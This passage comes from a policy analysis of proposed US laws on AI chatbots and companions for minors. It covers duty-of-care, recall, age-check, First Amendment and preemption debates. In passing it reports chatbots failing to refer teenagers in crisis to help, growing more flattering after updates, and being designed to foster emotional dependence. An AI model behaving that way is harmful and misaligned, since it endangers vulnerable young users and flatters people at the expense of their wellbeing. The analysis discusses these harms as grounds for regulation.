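The original bill also covers only services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot. Meta could argue that this excludes Instagram, even if Instagram offers AI characters. Teenagers who could not get consent for ChatGPT would then have a reason to use a chatbot inside a social network. Australia's regulator had the industry close a similar gap before registering the codes.

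Parental control over a chatbot's memory is also controversial. While the committee debated a separate privacy bill, Cruz argued that parents should be able to let a chatbot remember more, for example to help a child learn a language. Senator Maria Cantwell replied that unlimited memory was risky for children. Both have a point, but parents need to understand what the setting does before they can weigh these arguments.

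### A duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports the CHATBOT Act but wants to add a federal duty of care for how companies design, build and run chatbots. The duty could cover features that no specific rule mentions, such as a new reward for daily visits that replaces a banned notification. Companies would also have to test their products for risks to minors and publish the results.

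Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that voluntary promises are too easy to abandon, and reports that large AI companies kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The group also warns that teenagers may turn to chatbots with fewer safeguards, citing the popularity of romantic and sexual role-play apps. That popularity shows that teenagers want such apps, but not how many switch to them when another company becomes stricter.

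Required testing would probably have helped with ChatGPT for Teens, which did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to help. The group thinks OpenAI could have found this problem before launch, which is plausible because outside testers found it with a fixed set of prompts.

The main objection to a standard of reasonable care is that it is vague. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that companies would face expensive, frivolous lawsuits. To avoid them, companies might block useful material about mental health, eating disorders or sexuality. But courts have long applied this standard to other businesses, and a regulator could publish examples of adequate precautions. Companies would still face some uncertainty in the first years.

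A duty of care would also do little to deter an obscure app with nothing to lose, and users of more careful products might switch to it. Published test results would help because app stores and parents could use them to avoid the app without waiting for a lawsuit.

### Recall until proven safe

Under Bernstein's proposal, a regulator could take an unsafe companion off the market until its maker redesigned it and proved it safe. The long-term aim is approval before launch, but recall is more urgent because many companions are already on sale.

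Bernstein argues that the power to order recalls works mainly as a threat, since most recalls are voluntary. For example, suppose an AI companion would earn its maker 10 in its first year, but an untested version has a 30% chance of a recall that wipes out those earnings. Launching it untested is worth 7 on average. If testing costs 1 and cuts the chance of a recall to 5%, launching the tested version is worth 8.5 on average after the cost of testing, so the company would choose to test.

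Without the recall power, the untested version would be worth 10 and the tested one 9, so the company would skip the tests. With the recall power, the regulator has to act against only one tested product in 20. Rivals face the same risk of a recall, so a company that delays its launch for testing is less likely to lose users to one that doesn't.

Families who sue have to prove that a chatbot caused harm. A recall would shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show that its redesigned chatbot was safe.

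#### Cars and medicines

American carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no government approval before selling them. If a maker finds a safety defect, it must tell the regulator and the owners, and repair the cars for free. The regulator can investigate and order a recall, but makers start most recalls themselves.

Medicines face much stricter checks before sale. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) describes the laboratory, animal and human tests that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for drugs. A drug takes about nine years to reach the market, and a medical device takes about seven. The FDA can later withdraw its approval. It can order recalls of medical devices, but for most drugs it has to ask the maker to recall them, and the maker usually agrees.

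Chatbots differ from both because they keep changing after release. OpenAI can alter ChatGPT overnight, so a chatbot could pass a safety test in March and become much more flattering in April. Requiring new proof for every update would delay safety fixes, but requiring it only for major updates would give companies a reason to call their updates minor.

Car recalls are a partial precedent. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and issued the fix as a software update. Four months later the regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued. A company can fix a chatbot just as quickly, but someone needs to test the new version.

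The harms are also harder to measure than a brake failure. Brookings groups them into missing guardrails, addictive design and the replacement of real relationships. Scripted conversations can reveal missing guardrails within days, as Liao and colleagues showed for suicide risk, but lost friendships or social skills may take years to appear. Researchers could randomly assign teenagers to use an AI companion or not and compare them after a year, but by then the company would probably have replaced the model.

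A regulator would have to decide how much proof to require before a recalled companion could return. Requiring evidence about social development over several years would amount to a ban, while requiring only a crisis test could allow the return of companions that still encourage dependence. A workable compromise might be to require crisis tests before a companion returns and then monitor its users for signs of dependence.

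The think tank ITIF objects to comparing chatbots with tobacco or alcohol, because research does not show health harms of similar size. It also argues that all cigarettes contain the same harmful chemicals, while chatbots differ from one another. That is a good argument against banning every chatbot, but it also supports recalls, which can target the dangerous ones.

Bernstein describes the proposed bans on AI companions as recalls in practice. That description only partly fits the GUARD Act, because the bill gives companies no way to prove that a companion is safe for minors. They could offer it to minors again only by changing it so much that it no longer counted as a companion.

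### Objections to bans and age checks

ITIF and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argue that broad restrictions would take useful tools away from children. ITIF points out that a shortage of mental health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans, and that one in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental health advice. A chatbot is available at night, when a teenager may have nobody else to talk to. The digital rights group EFF adds that a conversational AI might help an isolated teenager practise social interaction.

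This objection is stronger for general assistants than for companion apps. In Liao and colleagues' crisis tests, companion apps rarely directed people to help, so teenagers who lost access to them would not lose a reliable substitute for care. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media told Mackie that families should not have to "trade off safety for access to AI innovations". But if the GUARD Act led ChatGPT to avoid emotional conversations, teenagers could lose one of the better sources of support.

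Privacy is a more serious problem with age checks. The Cato Institute argues that a company can keep minors out only by checking everyone's age. About 70,000 identity documents leaked from the chat platform Discord, which had collected them to comply with a British age-check law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation points out that millions of Americans have no current government identification, and that some people will give up a service rather than identify themselves.

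The GUARD Act would limit this danger by requiring companies to collect as little data as possible, delete it when they no longer need it, and not share it. A company could still suffer a breach before deleting the data. Checking age once through an app store would be safer than sending a document to every chatbot, because fewer companies would hold a copy.

ITIF proposes a less intrusive system in which parents could mark a device as a child's. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for this mark and block the child from that content. Adults would not have to prove their age. But the mark would be optional, so it would not protect children whose parents never set it. California's age signal also depends on parents, but companies there must treat users of unknown age as minors.

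Both think tanks would leave most decisions to parents, because families have different values and children mature at different rates. This works for parents who know what their child is using, but many young users have never talked with a parent about using AI safely. Parental access can also be dangerous. ITIF warns that the CHATBOT Act's conversation records could expose children whose parents do not have their interests at heart.

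Children may also get around a ban by using a false age or an adult's account, and those most attached to AI companions may move to foreign apps that ignore American law. But a ban would still protect the children who don't get around it.

### What courts may allow

The First Amendment limits what Congress can require, because age checks can keep children and adults from lawful speech. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court kept a federal law on online pornography blocked, reasoning that filters installed by parents would probably protect children while restricting less speech. The Cato Institute cites such rulings to argue for parental controls.

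The Court has since become more accepting of age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. Minors have no right to see that material, and the majority considered the burden on adults incidental. Congress therefore has a fairly strong case for requiring age checks on chatbots that produce pornography.

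However, most conversations with AI companions are not pornographic. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because children have free-speech rights too. The majority also doubted that a state could generally require a parent's consent before a child receives protected speech, which is a problem for the CHATBOT Act.

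Social media cases fall between these rulings. In August 2025 the Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent for social media while a challenge to it continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

Andy Jun of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, told Mackie that the GUARD Act was "a full ban" that would violate minors' right to receive information. Jun read the act's definitions as covering ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The amendment narrowed those definitions, and EFF accepts that it addressed some of the broadest concerns, but the reference to emotional disclosures still allows Jun's reading.

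A recall could be even harder to defend if courts treat a chatbot's words as speech. Requiring a company to prove its chatbot safe before offering it would resemble requiring a licence to publish, which courts are especially reluctant to allow. A recall over product design, such as notifications or missing age checks, would be easier to defend. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction in Garcia's lawsuit, but no higher court has settled the question.

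If courts struck down the GUARD Act's ban on companions, its criminal penalties for sexual content could survive, because the bill lets its other provisions stand.

### Preemption: a floor or a ceiling

Congress can set minimum rules and let states add stricter ones, or it can override state laws completely and bar states from going further.

The GUARD Act would set a minimum standard and preserve state laws that are "at least as protective", so New York's ban on companion features would probably survive. A federal law that overrode the ban would meet resistance in New York, where the legislature's vote was unanimous, according to the headline of Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

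Companies have some good reasons to want a ceiling. ITIF counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. Megan Stokes of the technology trade group CCIA told Mackie that some bills could cover a customer service chatbot just because it remembers an earlier conversation. A company can often handle different state rules by following the strictest one everywhere, but that doesn't work when states disagree about what is safe, as New York and California do about letting a chatbot remember a child's mental health problems.

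A strong national rule would solve the coordination problem more completely than state laws can, but a weak one that barred stricter state laws could bring the problem back. If Congress replaced a state rule against romantic role-play with a requirement for break reminders, each firm in the earlier example could restore the feature.

Firms with an expected legal cost *d* below 2 should welcome the change. Those with *d* between 2 and 6 should oppose it, because both firms would restore the feature and earn less than under the state rule. A company's position on a weak ceiling is therefore better evidence of its motives than its general support for "national rules".

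A ceiling is also hard to raise later. The main federal law on children's online privacy has protected only children under 13 since 1998. California, by contrast, replaced much of its first companion chatbot law within a year. A ceiling that expired after a few years would reduce this risk.

### Where federal efforts stand

Congress has so far resisted broad limits on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, but the order cannot override state laws by itself. In it, he also asked for federal legislation that would leave state child-safety protections in place.

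In June 2026 the White House offered to support federal online safety laws and age verification in exchange for blocking state AI laws, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). Free-speech groups objected. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed blocking some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft covered laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). State rules on how a chatbot treats children might survive, unless courts decided that limiting a model's behaviour counts as regulating its development.

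By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a broader bargain that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The value of this trade for children would depend on whether the duty of care covered everyday harms such as emotional dependence, as well as the catastrophic risks that usually concern model regulators.

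The narrower bills on children have advanced further.

| Bill | Main approach | Furthest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban on companions for minors | Passed Senate Judiciary Committee, 30 April 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental consent and controls | Passed Senate Commerce Committee, 5 August 2026 |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Duty of care for online platforms | Passed Senate Commerce Committee, 5 August 2026 |
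| Youth AI Privacy Act | No chatbot advertising to minors; limits on memory | Passed Senate Commerce Committee, 5 August 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Package of online safety measures, including chatbot rules | Passed the House, 29 June 2026 |

The Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 to advance the GUARD Act, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* (2026). The Commerce Committee passed its bills by voice vote. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that, as a concession, senators removed families' right to sue from the Youth AI Privacy Act. Other senators have introduced more chatbot bills, including one by Andy Kim and Jon Husted that would prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

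The House and Senate disagree about how strict the rules should be. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The Senate overwhelmingly passed an earlier Kids Online Safety Act in the previous Congress, but it stalled in the House. The current version covers social media, games, messaging and video streaming, so it may not apply to standalone chatbots.

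*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that progress might be slow. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. One such law, New York's ban on companion features for minors, takes effect on 1 January 2027.
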